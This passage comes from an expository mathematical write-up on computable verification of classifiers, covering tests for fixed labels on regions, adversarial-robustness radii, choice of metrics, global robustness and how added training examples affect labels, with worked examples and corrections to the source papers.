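- constantValue: (V ∧ K)(X) × C(X, k⊥) → 2⊥. It returns 1 if fixedValue returns 1 for some label, and 0 if fixedValue returns 0 for every label. Otherwise it gives no answer.

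All four questions are computable. The proof starts with Uₙ, the set of inputs that f labels n. This set is open, as the previous section noted. A machine can confirm that x is in Uₙ by running f on x and waiting for the label n, so it can compute a name of Uₙ from f and n.

The task existsValue is to test whether Uₙ meets A, and a machine can confirm this because A is overt. The task forallValue is to test whether Uₙ includes A, and a machine can confirm this because A is compact.

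For fixedValue, a machine runs forallValue for n and existsValue for each of the other labels in parallel. It returns 1 if forallValue confirms that every point of A has label n, and 0 if existsValue confirms that some point of A has a different label. These conditions cannot both hold, so the outcomes cannot conflict.

For constantValue, a machine runs fixedValue for all k labels in parallel. It returns 1 as soon as one run returns 1, and 0 once all of them have returned 0. If the answer is 0, two points of A have different labels. This is because fixedValue for label 0 can return 0 only if some point has another label, say m, and since fixedValue for label m has also returned 0, some point has a label other than m. Conversely, if two different labels occur in A, at least one of them differs from any given label n, so every run returns 0.

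If A is empty, forallValue confirms its claim for every label and constantValue returns 1, so a mistake in describing a region could produce a worthless proof. Ordinary verification has the same problem. A user can guard against it by using the overt information, which lets a machine confirm that A contains at least one point.

### What the answers tell a user

Crook and colleagues illustrate the first two tasks with a system that detects denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a server with traffic. Let A be a region of traffic data that indicate an attack. If existsValue confirms that the label "no attack" occurs in A, the system misses at least one attack. If forallValue confirms the label "attack" for all of A, the system recognises every attack in the region. (Crook and colleagues write n for the label in both cases, but the label has to change. If forallValue confirmed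 "no attack" for all of A, the system would miss every attack in it.)

existsValue proves nothing when it gives no answer, so the user should run forallValue for "attack" alongside it. Both may still run forever, because the system may give no answer for some traffic in A and label the rest correctly.

This example also assumes that someone can describe A. In practice, A will cover only some clear cases, such as traffic above a certain rate from more than a certain number of addresses, and the proof will apply only to those cases.

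The stock trader from the previous section, which buys, sells or keeps its position, shows what fixedValue adds. Let A be a region of very favourable market indicators, in which the system should always buy. If fixedValue for the label "buy" returns 1, the system always buys in A. If it returns 0, the system sells somewhere in A, which is a clear mistake. Crook and colleagues take the lack of an answer to mean that the system falls short of the ideal without making a clear mistake, because it sometimes keeps its position but never sells. This correctly describes the mathematical value ⊥, but the user never observes ⊥, so someone still waiting for fixedValue to return cannot conclude that the system never sells.

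For constantValue, the user does not need to know the correct label, only that all points of A are similar enough that they should share one. The answer 1 means that the classifier gives them all the same label, though that label could be wrong. The answer 0 is only a warning, because a real boundary between two classes may run through A, in which case the classifier is right to use both labels.

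### An example worked by hand

The classifier at the start of this section gives label 0 below 0.5, label 1 above, and no answer at 0.5. The first three tasks take label 0 as input. The four tasks give the following results on three regions.

| Region | existsValue | forallValue | fixedValue | constantValue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.4] | confirmed | confirmed | 1 | 1 |
| [0, 0.5] | confirmed | no answer | no answer | no answer |
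| [0, 0.6] | confirmed | no answer | 0 | 0 |

For [0, 0.4], a machine can run the program on the constant sequences 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. All four runs print 0 before they need an approximation beyond q₄, whose error is below 0.0625. Each result therefore holds for all inputs within 0.0625 of the number in question. This gives four overlapping intervals:

- from −0.0125 to 0.1125
- from 0.0875 to 0.2125
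- from 0.1875 to 0.3125
- from 0.2875 to 0.4125

Together they cover [0, 0.4], so every input in the region has label 0, and fixedValue returns 1. The cover does not have to be the smallest possible. A single run would have been enough here, because the program prints 0 on the constant sequence 0.2 after reading q₂, which shows that all inputs from 0 up to 0.45 have label 0.

In general, a machine is not given the useful runs in advance, but it can try the program on every finite list of rational numbers q₀, …, qₘ. Whenever the program prints 0 without reading past qₘ, every number that is within 2⁻ⁱ of qᵢ for all i up to m has label 0. These numbers form an open interval, possibly empty, which the machine adds to a list. It stops when finitely many intervals on the list cover the region. Every input with label 0 lies in one of these intervals, because the program must print 0 after reading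 some finite beginning of the input's name. So if every point of the region has label 0, the search ends by compactness.

On [0, 0.5], this search never ends. The program prints 0 only when qₙ + 2⁻ⁿ ≤ 0.5, so the intervals can come arbitrarily close to 0.5 but never contain it. The parallel search for a point with label 1 also runs forever, because the region has no such point. The single unanswered input, 0.5, is therefore enough to prevent a result.

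On [0, 0.6], the search for a cover fails for the same reason, but the search for another label succeeds. When the machine tries 0.6, the program prints 1 after reading q₄, since 0.6 − 0.0625 = 0.5375. So fixedValue returns 0. The test of 0.6 alone is enough to refute the claim that all inputs in the region have label 0.

### What model-agnostic means

The proofs above do not depend on the type of model because they require only that we can evaluate the classifier on approximations of an input. For example, they apply unchanged to a neural network with any computable activation function.

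Crook and colleagues observe that research on verifying deep networks has concentrated on forallValue and its generalisations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) formulates the standard problem this way, as proving that a neighbourhood of an input lies inside the set where a property holds. Many methods rely on activation functions made of straight pieces, such as max(0, x), and treat regions as polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. This specialisation allows efficient algorithms but makes the methods less flexible than more general ones. If the network uses the S-shaped sigmoid function instead, even the theory behind the method has to change, which Crook and colleagues find "somewhat disappointing".

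Interval analysis is a common way to evaluate a real classifier on approximations. Each step of the computation takes an interval instead of a number and returns an interval that contains all possible results. Suppose a simple model computes the score 1 − 2x and gives label 0 when the score is positive. For x in [0, 0.4], the score lies between 0.2 and 1, so one calculation proves that the whole region has label 0. For x in [0, 0.6], the score lies between −0.2 and 1, so the calculation is inconclusive and the machine has to divide the region into smaller pieces.

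*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) describes interval analysis as a common way to prove that a network gives the same label to all neighbouring inputs. It also proves that for every ideal robust classifier, there is a floating-point network that makes exactly the same predictions and can be proved robust by interval analysis alone. This result shows only that such a network exists. An already trained network may make the same predictions and still give intervals too wide to be useful.

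Model-agnostic verification still requires more than black-box access to the classifier. Suppose a service accepts a picture and returns only a label. For any finite set of queries, another classifier could give the same answers but return a different label, or no answer, on some small region between the queried points. Finitely many queries therefore cannot confirm a claim about all points of an interval. The procedure for forallValue succeeds because it also uses information about how much of the input the program had read when it printed the label. Getting this information requires access to the program, or at least to a version of it that accepts intervals.

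Testing every rational number in a region would not be enough to show that every input there has a given label. For example, a classifier might give label 0 everywhere except at √2/4 (about 0.354), where it gives no answer. This classifier is computable, because a program can print 0 once it has confirmed that the input differs from √2/4. Every rational number in [0, 0.4] has label 0, but √2/4 does not. Rational test points are sufficient for existsValue, because any point with label n has rational neighbours with the same label. Point queries can therefore find a wrong label, but ruling one out requires covering the region.

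On an interval, forallValue uses the cover mainly to prove that the classifier leaves no gaps. As the previous section showed, a classifier that answers every input in a connected region gives them all the same label. Given a guarantee that the classifier left no gaps in [0, 0.4], a machine could therefore determine the label of every input there by running the classifier on just one.

Regions that are not connected behave differently. *Exhaustible sets in higher-type computation* (2008) calls a set exhaustible if a program can take any computable property that returns yes or no at every point of the set and decide whether it holds throughout the set. The infinite sequences of zeros and ones form such a set, although there are uncountably many of them. Suppose a classifier gives a label to every such sequence and never reads more than the first three digits. Running it once for each of the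 eight possible beginnings then gives all its labels. Every classifier that always answers on this set has some bound on the number of digits it reads, because the set is compact, and a machine can find a bound by trying longer and longer beginnings. In this case fixedValue always returns 1 or 0.

Finite test sets are a trivial case for the theory of computation. A finite set of points is compact because a machine can run the classifier on each point and wait until all runs have given the label n, and it is overt because the machine can wait until one run has. All four tasks are then computable for any classifier, but they amount to ordinary testing and give no information about inputs outside the set. Even a finite set can be far too large to test in practice, as with the rounded pictures described earlier.

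## Adversarial examples and the distance to the nearest one

A user can look for adversarial examples near an input x by running constantValue, the test for a single label, on a region around x. But the user must first define which inputs count as near. Crook and colleagues therefore add a distance to the space of inputs. They also show how a machine can approximate the distance at which a different label first appears, so the user doesn't have to fix a radius in advance.

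### Computable metric spaces and compact balls

A metric assigns a distance d(x, y) to any two points. The distance is zero only if x = y, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter. A computable metric space is a metric space with a sequence of points a₀, a₁, a₂, … that comes arbitrarily close to every point. A machine must also be able to compute the distance between any two points in the sequence. A name of x is a list of points from this sequence whose nth entry lies within 2⁻ⁿ of x. On the real line, the rational numbers can serve as the sequence. For pictures with 784 pixels, we can use the pictures with rational pixel values and define the distance as the greatest difference at any pixel. Crook and colleagues note that the definition covers nearly every metric space considered in real analysis.

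The closed ball of radius r around x contains all points at distance at most r from x, and the open ball contains those at distance less than r. To confirm that a whole ball has one label, a machine must be given the ball as a compact set. In n-dimensional space every closed ball is compact, but some metric spaces have closed balls that are not.

*Effective local compactness and the hyperspace of located sets* (Pauly, 2019) gives an example of a space made of a centre and infinitely many segments of length 1. Segment n begins at distance 2⁻ⁿ from the centre, and the distance between points on different segments is the sum of their distances from the centre. For every n ≥ 2, the closed ball of radius 1/2 around the centre contains the point a quarter of the way along segment n, and any two of these points are more than 1/2 apart. Suppose a classifier gives label 0 to the whole space, but its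 program always reads an approximation of the input with an error below 1/4 before it prints the label. Each run then covers at most one of these points, so no finite number of runs can prove that the whole ball has label 0. The same difficulty arises if the inputs are arbitrary continuous signals instead of lists of numbers.

A space is effectively locally compact if a machine can take any point x and any open set U containing x, and find an open set V and a compact set K such that x lies in V, V in K, and K in U. In a computable metric space, this amounts to finding a radius for each x at which the closed ball is compact, together with a name of that ball as a compact set. The machine can then obtain all smaller closed balls around x. Pauly constructs a space in which every point has a compact ball around it, but which is not effectively locally compact, because finding the radius for certain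 points would require a bound on how many symbols a given Turing machine will ever write.

### The task locallyConstant

The task locallyConstant: X × ℝ⁺ × C(X, k⊥) → 2⊥ takes an input x, a radius r > 0 and a classifier f. In the theorem of Crook and colleagues, it has the following values:

- It returns 1 if f gives the same label to every point of the closed ball of radius r around x.
- It returns 0 if f gives different labels to two points of the open ball of radius r around x.
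- Otherwise it gives no answer.

The theorem is that locallyConstant is computable if X is an effectively locally compact computable metric space in which every closed ball is compact. The preprint also has a version without the condition on closed balls, in which the machine first computes a bound for each x and then accepts only radii below it. The open interval (0, 1) needs this version because the closed ball of radius 0.5 around 0.5 is the whole space, which is not compact. The closed ball of radius 0.4 around the same point is the compact interval [0.1, 0.9].

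For the answer 1, the machine runs forallValue on the closed ball for all k labels in parallel, which it can do because the ball is compact. For the answer 0, it runs existsValue for all labels on the open ball together with its limit points, and waits until it has confirmed two labels. A machine can always obtain this set as an overt set, because it can search for members of the sequence a₀, a₁, … at distance less than r from x. Adding the limit points does not change which labels existsValue can confirm, because the inputs with a given label form an open set, so if a limit point has that label, some points of the open ball have it too.

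The two answers use different balls because the machine has only approximations of x and r. To confirm a single label, it searches for a slightly larger ball that finitely many runs cover, and compactness guarantees that one exists whenever the closed ball has a single label. To confirm two labels, it searches for two differently labelled points whose distances from x are certainly less than r, because it can never confirm that a distance is exactly r.

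An open ball would not work for the answer 1. In the previous section's example, every point in the open ball of radius 0.25 around 0.25 has label 0. A machine that confirmed this from approximations of the radius would also confirm it for slightly larger balls, which contain the unanswered input 0.5.

In n-dimensional space, the choice of ball matters less for the answer 0, because if a point at distance exactly r has a different label, so do points slightly closer to x. Crook and colleagues illustrate one way of getting no answer by drawing a disc with a second label on its edge but not inside it. No continuous classifier can produce this pattern in the plane.

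It can occur in a space with gaps, such as the whole numbers. Let f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The open ball of radius 1 around 0 contains only 0, but the closed ball also contains 1, so locallyConstant gives no answer. With radius 1.5 it returns 0. A lemma that Pauly quotes shows that, around any point of a computable metric space, the closed ball differs from the open ball together with its limit points for at most countably many radii. A small change of radius is therefore enough to avoid these exceptions.

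The published paper also contains an informal definition, in which 0 means that some point closer than r to x has a different label from x. The theorem instead compares any two points of the ball. If x has a label, the definitions agree, because at least one of two differently labelled points must have a different label from x. But if x lies on the hyperplane of a support vector machine, it has no label, and the theorem's version returns 0 for every radius while the informal version never returns a value. Both versions are computable. The informal one is closer to the usual meaning of an adversarial example, since a neighbour's label can't differ from that of x if x has none. The theorem's version seems more useful as a warning, because it can report that x lies near a boundary even when the classifier gives x no label.

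### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels each point (a, b) in the plane by the sign of s = 3a + 4b − 10 and gives no answer when s = 0. At the point (1, 1), s is −3, so the label is "negative". Moving a distance r changes s by at most 5r, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. The line s = 0 is therefore 3/5 = 0.6 away, and its nearest point is (1.36, 1.48).

With radius 0.5, s lies between −5.5 and −0.5 on the closed ball, so every point has the label "negative" and locallyConstant returns 1. With radius 0.7, s ranges from −6.5 to 0.5, so the machine will eventually find a point with the other label and return 0. One such point is (1.39, 1.52), at distance 0.65, where s = 0.25.

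With radius 0.6, s ranges from −6 to 0. No point has the label "positive", but the classifier gives no answer at (1.36, 1.48), so locallyConstant gives none either. No other procedure could correctly answer 1 or 0 here. It would have to answer after reading finitely many approximations of the radius, so it would give the same answer for some radii slightly above and below 0.6. The answer 1 would be wrong for the larger radii, and 0 would be wrong for the smaller ones.

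### Approximating the critical radius

A machine can also search for the radius at which the answer changes. The safe radius is the supremum (least upper bound) of all r for which the closed ball of radius r around x has a single label. The unsafe radius is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of all r for which the open ball of radius r around x contains a point with a different label from x.

A machine can approximate the safe radius from below. It runs forallValue for all labels and all positive rational radii in parallel, and each success gives a lower bound. To bound the unsafe radius from above, it runs the classifier on x and on the points a₀, a₁, a₂, …. Whenever a point has a different label from x, its distance from x is an upper bound. This search does not need compact balls.

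The safe radius of a labelled input is never greater than the unsafe radius. If they are equal, the machine can compute their common value to any accuracy by running until a lower and an upper bound are close enough together. Crook and colleagues call this value OptimalRadius. In the example above, it is 0.6. Once the machine has confirmed a single label up to distance 0.599 and found a different label at distance 0.601, it has computed the value to within 0.002.

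Every labelled input has a positive safe radius, because the inputs with its label form an open set. Saying that a classifier is robust at x "for some radius" therefore means only that x has a label, so a robustness claim has to include the size of the radius to be informative.

The unsafe radius is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, though a nearest one may not exist. In the example, there are points labelled "positive" at distances arbitrarily close to 0.6, but none at exactly 0.6. Machine learning researchers have long searched for small distances of this kind. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recounts that Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image, in Euclidean length, that gives it a chosen wrong label. They posed this as an optimisation problem because adversarial examples are sparse in such a high-dimensional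 space, which made random sampling near an image an inefficient way to find them.

Any adversarial example that such a search finds gives an upper bound on the unsafe radius, even if a closer example exists, but a search that finds nothing gives no lower bound on the safe radius. Crook and colleagues' preprint describes a later method, DeepFool, which moves an image step by step towards the nearest hyperplane. DeepFool's inventors used it to compare the robustness of classifiers. Such comparisons depend on the quality of the search, because a weaker search finds more distant examples and makes the same model look more robust.

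### When the two radii differ

Suppose a network on the real line gives label 1 the score 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and label 0 one minus that, and assigns a label only when its score exceeds 0.9. Numbers above ln 9 (about 2.197) then have label 1, numbers below −2.197 have label 0, and those in between get no answer. For the input 3, the safe radius (the distance to the nearest input without label 1) is about 0.803, and the unsafe radius (the distance to the nearest input with label 0) is about 5.197. With a threshold of 0.5, both would be 3. Raising the threshold moves the nearest adversarial example further away only because the model answers less often, so reporting the unsafe radius alone would make this look like an improvement.

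Crook and colleagues try to exclude such cases by limiting OptimalRadius to pairs of x and f where x has a label, some other input has a different label, and every ring around x, however thin, contains a labelled input. They then define OptimalRadius as both the safe radius and the unsafe radius, but the conditions do not make the two equal. In the threshold example, every ring around 3 contains labelled numbers above 3, so all three conditions hold, but the radii are 0.803 and 5.197.

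A single unlabelled point can make the safe and unsafe radii differ. Suppose a classifier on the plane gives label 0 to all points at distance less than 5 from x, except for one point at distance 1, where it gives no answer. It gives label 1 to all points beyond distance 5. The safe radius is then 1 and the unsafe radius is 5, even though every ring around x contains labelled points.

The mistake appears in both the preprint and the published version. An easy correction is to require that the two radii be equal and finite. The procedure described above then computes OptimalRadius without any of the three conditions. A support vector machine meets this requirement at every labelled input, because both labels occur arbitrarily close to each point of its hyperplane.

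The bounds are useful even if a user never finds out whether the radii are equal. Crook and colleagues suggest running locallyConstant in an autonomous car to check whether to trust the classifier on the current sensor data. If the car tests only one fixed radius, it may still have no answer when it has to act. If it collects lower bounds instead, it can use the largest radius confirmed so far, and its designers can decide beforehand how large that radius must be.

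### Choosing the metric and the radius

With OptimalRadius, the user doesn't have to choose a radius but must still choose a metric. In their preprint, Crook and colleagues mention a theorem of Matthias Schröder that guarantees a computable metric for a large class of spaces, but add that it "does not tell us which metric to use". The choice of units also affects the distance. If a and b in the example above are lengths in metres, recording a in centimetres changes the point to (100, 1) and the score to 0.03a + 4b − 10. The classifier is the same, but the Euclidean distance to the line rises from 0.6 to about 0.75.

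Whether a change to a picture is small depends on the metric. The preprint describes one attack, the fast gradient sign method, that changes the entire image imperceptibly, and another, based on saliency maps, that changes a small region a great deal. Raising all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives a greatest pixel difference of 0.1 and a Euclidean distance of 2.8. Changing one pixel from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both metrics. So a ball of radius 0.5 in the first metric includes the change to the whole picture but not the change to one pixel, while a Euclidean ball of radius 1.5 includes only the change to one pixel.

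The radius can be set to the measurement error. If measurements are accurate only to within ε and there is an adversarial example within ε, the classifier might have given the true value a different label. Crook and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates gravitational waves from terrestrial noise in detector data. A negligible change in the readings could change the label from gravitational wave to noise.

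This choice assumes a firm limit on the error and a metric that fits it. If each of 1,000 readings can be off by 0.01, the largest difference in any one reading is 0.01, but the Euclidean distance can reach about 0.32. The choice does not assume that all inputs in the ball belong to the same true class, so the answer 0 is again only a warning. The measurement may be too coarse to show which side of a real boundary the input is on.

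Domain knowledge can support a stronger conclusion. Crook and colleagues argue that changing a few pixels can never turn a picture of an elephant into one of a car. They propose measuring the distance between two pictures by the number of pixels at which they differ, known as the Hamming distance. Any adversarial example within a suitable radius then proves that the classifier is at fault. This assumes that the true class never changes within that radius, which a domain expert has to justify.

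But the theorem does not apply to the Hamming distance if pixel values are real numbers. Any two different pictures are then at least 1 apart, and there are uncountably many pictures, so no sequence can come arbitrarily close to all of them. The theorem applies if pixels have only 256 possible values, but Crook and colleagues wanted to avoid this rounding. A user can keep real-valued pixels by describing the region directly. The pictures that differ from a given one in at most three pixels form a union of about 80 million three-dimensional cubes, one for each choice of three pixels. This union is compact and overt, so constantValue can handle it without a metric.

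Some harmless changes to an image are large in all the usual pixelwise metrics. Shifting a black-and-white drawing sideways by one pixel turns some pixels from 0 to 1. If distance means the greatest pixel difference, the shifted drawing is at distance 1 from the original, and the closed ball of radius 1 around the original contains every picture. For the autonomous car, Crook and colleagues assume a metric that models the effects of lighting, camera angle and sensor defects, though constructing one may be the harder part of the work.

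In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri object that a single radius for all inputs is artificial, because data can be so varied that robust regions should be larger in some places than in others. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves a relevant lemma. If a classifier is robust with radius ε at two inputs with different labels, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would need both labels. So if two training examples from different classes are 0.1 apart and the classifier labels both correctly, any common radius must be below 0.05, even though a much larger radius might be reasonable everywhere else.

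*Adaptive Neighbourhoods for the Discovery of Adversarial Examples* (2021), by Morgan, Pauly and two colleagues, adapts the size of the neighbourhood to the data. The *API* documentation for the accompanying software, adaptive-neighbourhoods, describes a function that takes labelled examples and returns a neighbourhood size for each. The function expands the neighbourhoods from a very small initial step, 10⁻⁷ by default, taking into account how densely the examples lie and which classes they belong to. The initial step must be small enough not to reach an example of another class.

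This method requires less knowledge of the subject, but it assumes that the training labels are correct and that the examples show roughly where the classes lie. If nobody has collected examples of a rare class, a neighbourhood may include inputs from that class, and the model may be classifying a supposed adversarial example there correctly. The method also sets neighbourhood sizes only for the supplied examples, so new inputs in operation need a separate rule.

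### Robustness at a point and robustness everywhere

So far, robustness has been a property of a classifier at one input. Leino and colleagues call a model ε-locally robust at x if it makes the same prediction on all inputs within ε of x. They observe that only a degenerate model can have this property at every input.

For example, suppose the classifier that uses the sign of s = 3a + 4b − 10 answered every input and were robust with radius 0.1 everywhere. The straight line from (1, 1) to (2, 2) can be divided into 15 equal steps, each shorter than 0.1. No step could change the label, so both points would have the same label. But s is −3 at the first point and 4 at the second, so their labels differ. The same argument applies in any connected metric space, because chains of short steps join any two of its points. It does not depend on continuity or computability, so it also covers ordinary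 models that break ties by a fixed rule. The contradiction remains if the radius varies from input to input, because the inputs with each label would still form an open set, and the earlier proof about connected spaces would apply.

Robustness at every input therefore requires gaps between regions with different labels. Leino and colleagues add an output ⊥ for inputs that the model cannot certify, and call a model ε-globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other have different labels, where ⊥ does not count as a label. In the example with the line, a model that returns ⊥ within 0.1 of the line is 0.2-globally robust, because inputs with different labels are more than 0.2 apart. A model that always returns ⊥ also satisfies the definition, so we also need to measure how often the model answers correctly.

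Leino and colleagues build such models by adding a score for ⊥. They use bounds on how fast the network's scores can change to calculate how much the other labels could gain on the leading one when the input changes by ε. If the bounds allow another label to overtake it, ⊥ gets the highest score. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, their model reached a verified-robust accuracy of 63% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, meaning that it labelled 63% of the test pictures correctly and certified them as robust at that radius. A change of that size is enough to shift all 784 pixels by about 0.056 each.

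Their ⊥ is an explicit refusal, like the extra label "unsure" discussed earlier. With real-valued inputs, a computable classifier therefore still cannot give any answer, even ⊥, at the edge of the gap. Floating-point software hides this difficulty by rounding.

A machine can refute the global robustness of a given classifier on n-dimensional space by finding two differently labelled inputs less than ε apart. It cannot in general confirm global robustness by running the classifier, because an input with no label so far may still receive one. Leino and colleagues avoid this problem by building the model so that a proof establishes its global robustness in advance.

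Other researchers define global robustness differently. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several competing definitions and concludes that the field still needs a precise one. One of these definitions limits how much each output score may change, without mentioning labels. A network can meet this limit and still label two nearby pictures differently, for example if its scores change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51.

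## Learners and the training data

The tasks so far start from a finished classifier. But that classifier depends on the training data and method its makers chose, and slightly different examples might have produced one that assigns different labels. Crook and colleagues therefore treat training as a computation too, and ask which of its properties a machine can confirm.

### Learners as continuous functions

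Crook and colleagues define a learner as a continuous function from finite lists of labelled examples (x₀, n₀), …, (xₗ, nₗ) to classifiers. Learners form the represented space C((X × **k**)\*, C(X, k⊥)), where the star denotes finite lists. Every example carries one of the k labels, so ⊥ never appears in training data. The definition treats training as a single step and leaves out how the model changes during training.

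A simple case is the nearest-neighbour learner, which gives an input the label of the closest example. Its classifier answers n once it has confirmed that some example with label n is closer than every example with another label. Suppose the inputs are the numbers in [0, 10] and the data are (2, 0) and (8, 1), so 2 has label 0 and 8 has label 1. The classifier then answers 0 below 5 and 1 above 5, and gives no answer at 5.

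As before, a label depends on finitely many approximations, here of the training inputs and of the point y being labelled. A small enough change to any of the inputs or to y therefore leaves y's label the same, but how small depends on y. Crook and colleagues also give a looser version, in which two very similar lists can never lead to distinct labels for the same point. That is false if a single limit on the size of the change has to work for all points. For example, moving the training example at 8 to 8.02 moves the boundary from 5 to 5.01, which changes the label of 5.005 from 1 to 0.

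This requirement excludes learners that test real numbers for equality. For example, a learner on the real line cannot memorise its data by labelling only the training inputs, because the inputs with a given label must form an open set. A learner also cannot behave differently depending on whether two of its examples are identical.

Crook gives a related example from regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label. The task is to find a line that minimises the sum of squared errors. If the data are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the slope is 1. Replacing the second point with (0.5, 0.7) gives a slope of 1.4, and replacing it with (0.05, 0.3) gives 6. If both points are (0, 0), every line through the origin fits perfectly. But a machine has to output an approximate slope after reading finitely many approximations to the data, and any slope it outputs could be wrong, because the second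 point could still turn out to be (t, √t) for some tiny t, which requires a slope of 1/√t. The task is computable if at least two of the points have different x-coordinates.

Continuity does not limit how the learned model changes when someone adds a training example or changes a label, because the number of examples and the labels are discrete. Those changes need separate tests.

### Reproducing the training labels

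No learner can always produce a classifier that gives every training input its label from the data, because the same input may appear twice with different labels. Matching every label is also not always desirable, since some labels may be wrong.

The task doesDeviate: C((X × **k**)\*, C(X, k⊥)) → S leaves contradictory data aside. It takes a learner and confirms that there is some list of examples, with all inputs different, for which the classifier gives one of the training inputs a wrong label. Crook and colleagues assume that the space X is overt and that a machine can confirm when two of its points differ. (Spaces with the second property are called computably Hausdorff, and the real numbers are one.)

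Crook and colleagues prove this in the preprint by examining only the quantifiers. A machine can confirm that the inputs in a given list differ, run the learner's classifier on each, and wait for a wrong label, so "this list shows a deviation" is semidecidable. If X is overt, the space of all finite lists is overt too, so "some list shows a deviation" is also semidecidable, by the fact about "there exists" from the section on regions.

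Any learner on the real line that always returns a single threshold, with one label on each side, must mislabel at least one example in the data (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and doesDeviate will confirm this. For the nearest-neighbour learner, the search runs forever, because a training input is always its own nearest neighbour.

No comparable procedure confirms that a learner never deviates from its training data, because that is a "for all" statement over lists of every length, and the space of such lists is not compact. A deviation is also hard to interpret, since it may show either that the learner is too simple for its task or that it sensibly ignores outliers.

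### The effect of one more example

Users usually care less about all possible training data than about the data they have. Crook and colleagues ask whether a classification would survive one more example. The task robustPoint takes an input x, a list of examples and a learner:

- It returns 1 if x has a label and keeps it whatever single example we add.
- It returns 0 if x has a label and some single added example gives it a different one.
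- Otherwise it gives no answer.

Here X must be both compact and overt. The proof that the task is computable starts with fixed data and one added example. A machine can run the old and new classifiers on x and wait for both labels, so "the labels agree" and "the labels differ" are both semidecidable. The added input ranges over X and the added label over a finite set. Since X is compact, a machine can confirm that the labels agree for every added example, and since X is overt, it can confirm that they differ for at least one. The same proof works for any fixed number of added examples.

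The real line is not compact, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The preprint suggests restricting the added examples to a compact region around the points of interest, but this can exclude the most damaging additions. Suppose a learner averages the examples of each label and gives each input the label with the closer average. With the data (2, 0) and (8, 1), the boundary is 5. Adding (1000, 1) raises the second average to 504 and the boundary to 253, so the original example at 8 gets label 0. A test restricted to additions between 0 and 10 would not cover this case.

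The task robustRegion extends robustPoint to a compact and overt region A. It returns 1 if robustPoint returns 1 for every x in A, and 0 if robustPoint returns 0 for some x in A. The proof applies the two quantifier facts again, this time to x. Crook's thesis also uses the name globallyRobust for the special case where A is the whole space.

The answer 1 requires every point of A to have a label, so on a connected space globallyRobust can return 1 only if the classifier is constant. The useful regions are well away from any boundary.

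### Sparse and dense data

robustPoint allows the added example to lie exactly at x, with another label. Crook and colleagues concede that it would not be surprising if the classifier then followed the new example. The nearest-neighbour learner always does, unless x is already a training input. So no amount of data makes it robust at any other point, even with a million examples in [0, 10]. Crook and colleagues write that a lack of robustness under one added example indicates too little training data, but for this learner it indicates nothing of the kind.

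They therefore define a second notion that keeps the added examples at a distance. Let X be a compact computable metric space, and fix a learner, a number N of permitted additions and a distance ε > 0.

- The data are dense at x if every way of adding up to N examples, all at distance at least ε from x, gives x the same label.
- The data are sparse at x if two such additions, with all new examples more than ε away from x, give x two different labels.

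Adding no data also counts as an addition, so the data can be dense at x only if they already determine its label. The task SprsOrDns returns 1 if the data are dense at x, returns 0 if they are sparse, and gives no answer otherwise.

It is computable, again because of its quantifiers. Density is a "for all" statement about added inputs at distance at least ε, which form a compact set because X is compact. Sparsity is a "there exists" statement about added inputs at distance more than ε. In any computable metric space, a machine can obtain this second set, together with its limit points, as an overt set. Only the density definition includes inputs at distance exactly ε, for the same reason that locallyConstant uses a closed ball for one answer and an open ball for the other.

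For the earlier nearest-neighbour learner with the data (2, 0) and (8, 1) and N = 1, the input 1 has label 0 because its nearest example is 2. With ε = 2, a new example must lie at 3 or above, so 2 remains the nearest and the data are dense at 1. But adding (1, 1) changes the label to 1, so robustPoint returns 0. At the input 4, the nearest example is 2, at distance 2. With ε = 1, we may add (5.5, 1), which is 1.5 away and changes the label from 0 to 1, so the data are sparse at 4.

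| Input | Label from the data | robustPoint | SprsOrDns, ε = 1 | SprsOrDns, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no answer | dense |
| 2 | 0 | no answer | dense | dense |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | sparse | no answer |
| 5 | none | no answer | sparse | sparse |

The missing answers all come from ties. At the input 2, adding (2, 1) puts both labels at distance zero, so the classifier returns no label but never switches to 1. At the input 1 with ε = 1, adding (0, 1) creates a tie at distance 1, while points further away have no effect. The input 5 has no label at first, but adding (7.5, 0) gives it label 0 and adding (7.5, 1) gives it label 1.

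Unlike robustness, density depends on the amount of data. With ε = 1, the two examples are dense only between 1 and 3 and between 7 and 9. If we had an example at each whole number from 0 to 10, every input would have an example within 0.5, and the data would be dense at every input that has a label. Suppose the examples up to 5 have label 0 and the rest have label 1. The input 5.5 is then equally close to examples with different labels, and no example added at distance 1 or more can break the tie. Crook and colleagues say it would make sense to call the data sparse at such points too, but that this would destroy the algorithmic properties of the test. To run the test, a machine would then have to confirm that the classifiers never answer.

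If N = 1, robustness implies density, because a label that does not change when any single point is added to the training data also does not change when the added point is at distance ε or more. The converse is false, as the input 1 in the table shows. The published paper reverses the implication ("Density implies robustness"), and Crook's thesis repeats the mistake, although both go on to describe points that are dense but not robust.

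For larger N, neither property implies the other. For example, suppose a learner gives every input the most common label in the data, which contain four examples of label 0 and two of label 1. Adding one example doesn't change any label, so every input is robust. Adding three examples with label 1 changes every label, so for N = 3 the data are sparse everywhere, provided the space has room for additions more than ε away.

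Both N and ε must be chosen carefully. If ε is larger than the whole space, no additions are possible, so the data are dense at every labelled input and density tells us nothing. Crook and colleagues say only that, if N and ε are well chosen, we can make reasonable assertions about dense points, while sparse points need outside knowledge of the true labels.

Other machine learning researchers use "sparse" for parts of the input space that contain few examples. They often measure this with a kernel density estimate, which adds up the similarities between a point and the examples. The result depends on a width parameter, since a very small width makes each example similar only to itself and a very large one makes all examples similar to each other. The estimate also does not take the learner into account, whereas SprsOrDns tests whether the missing examples would change a label.

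### A support vector machine and underspecification

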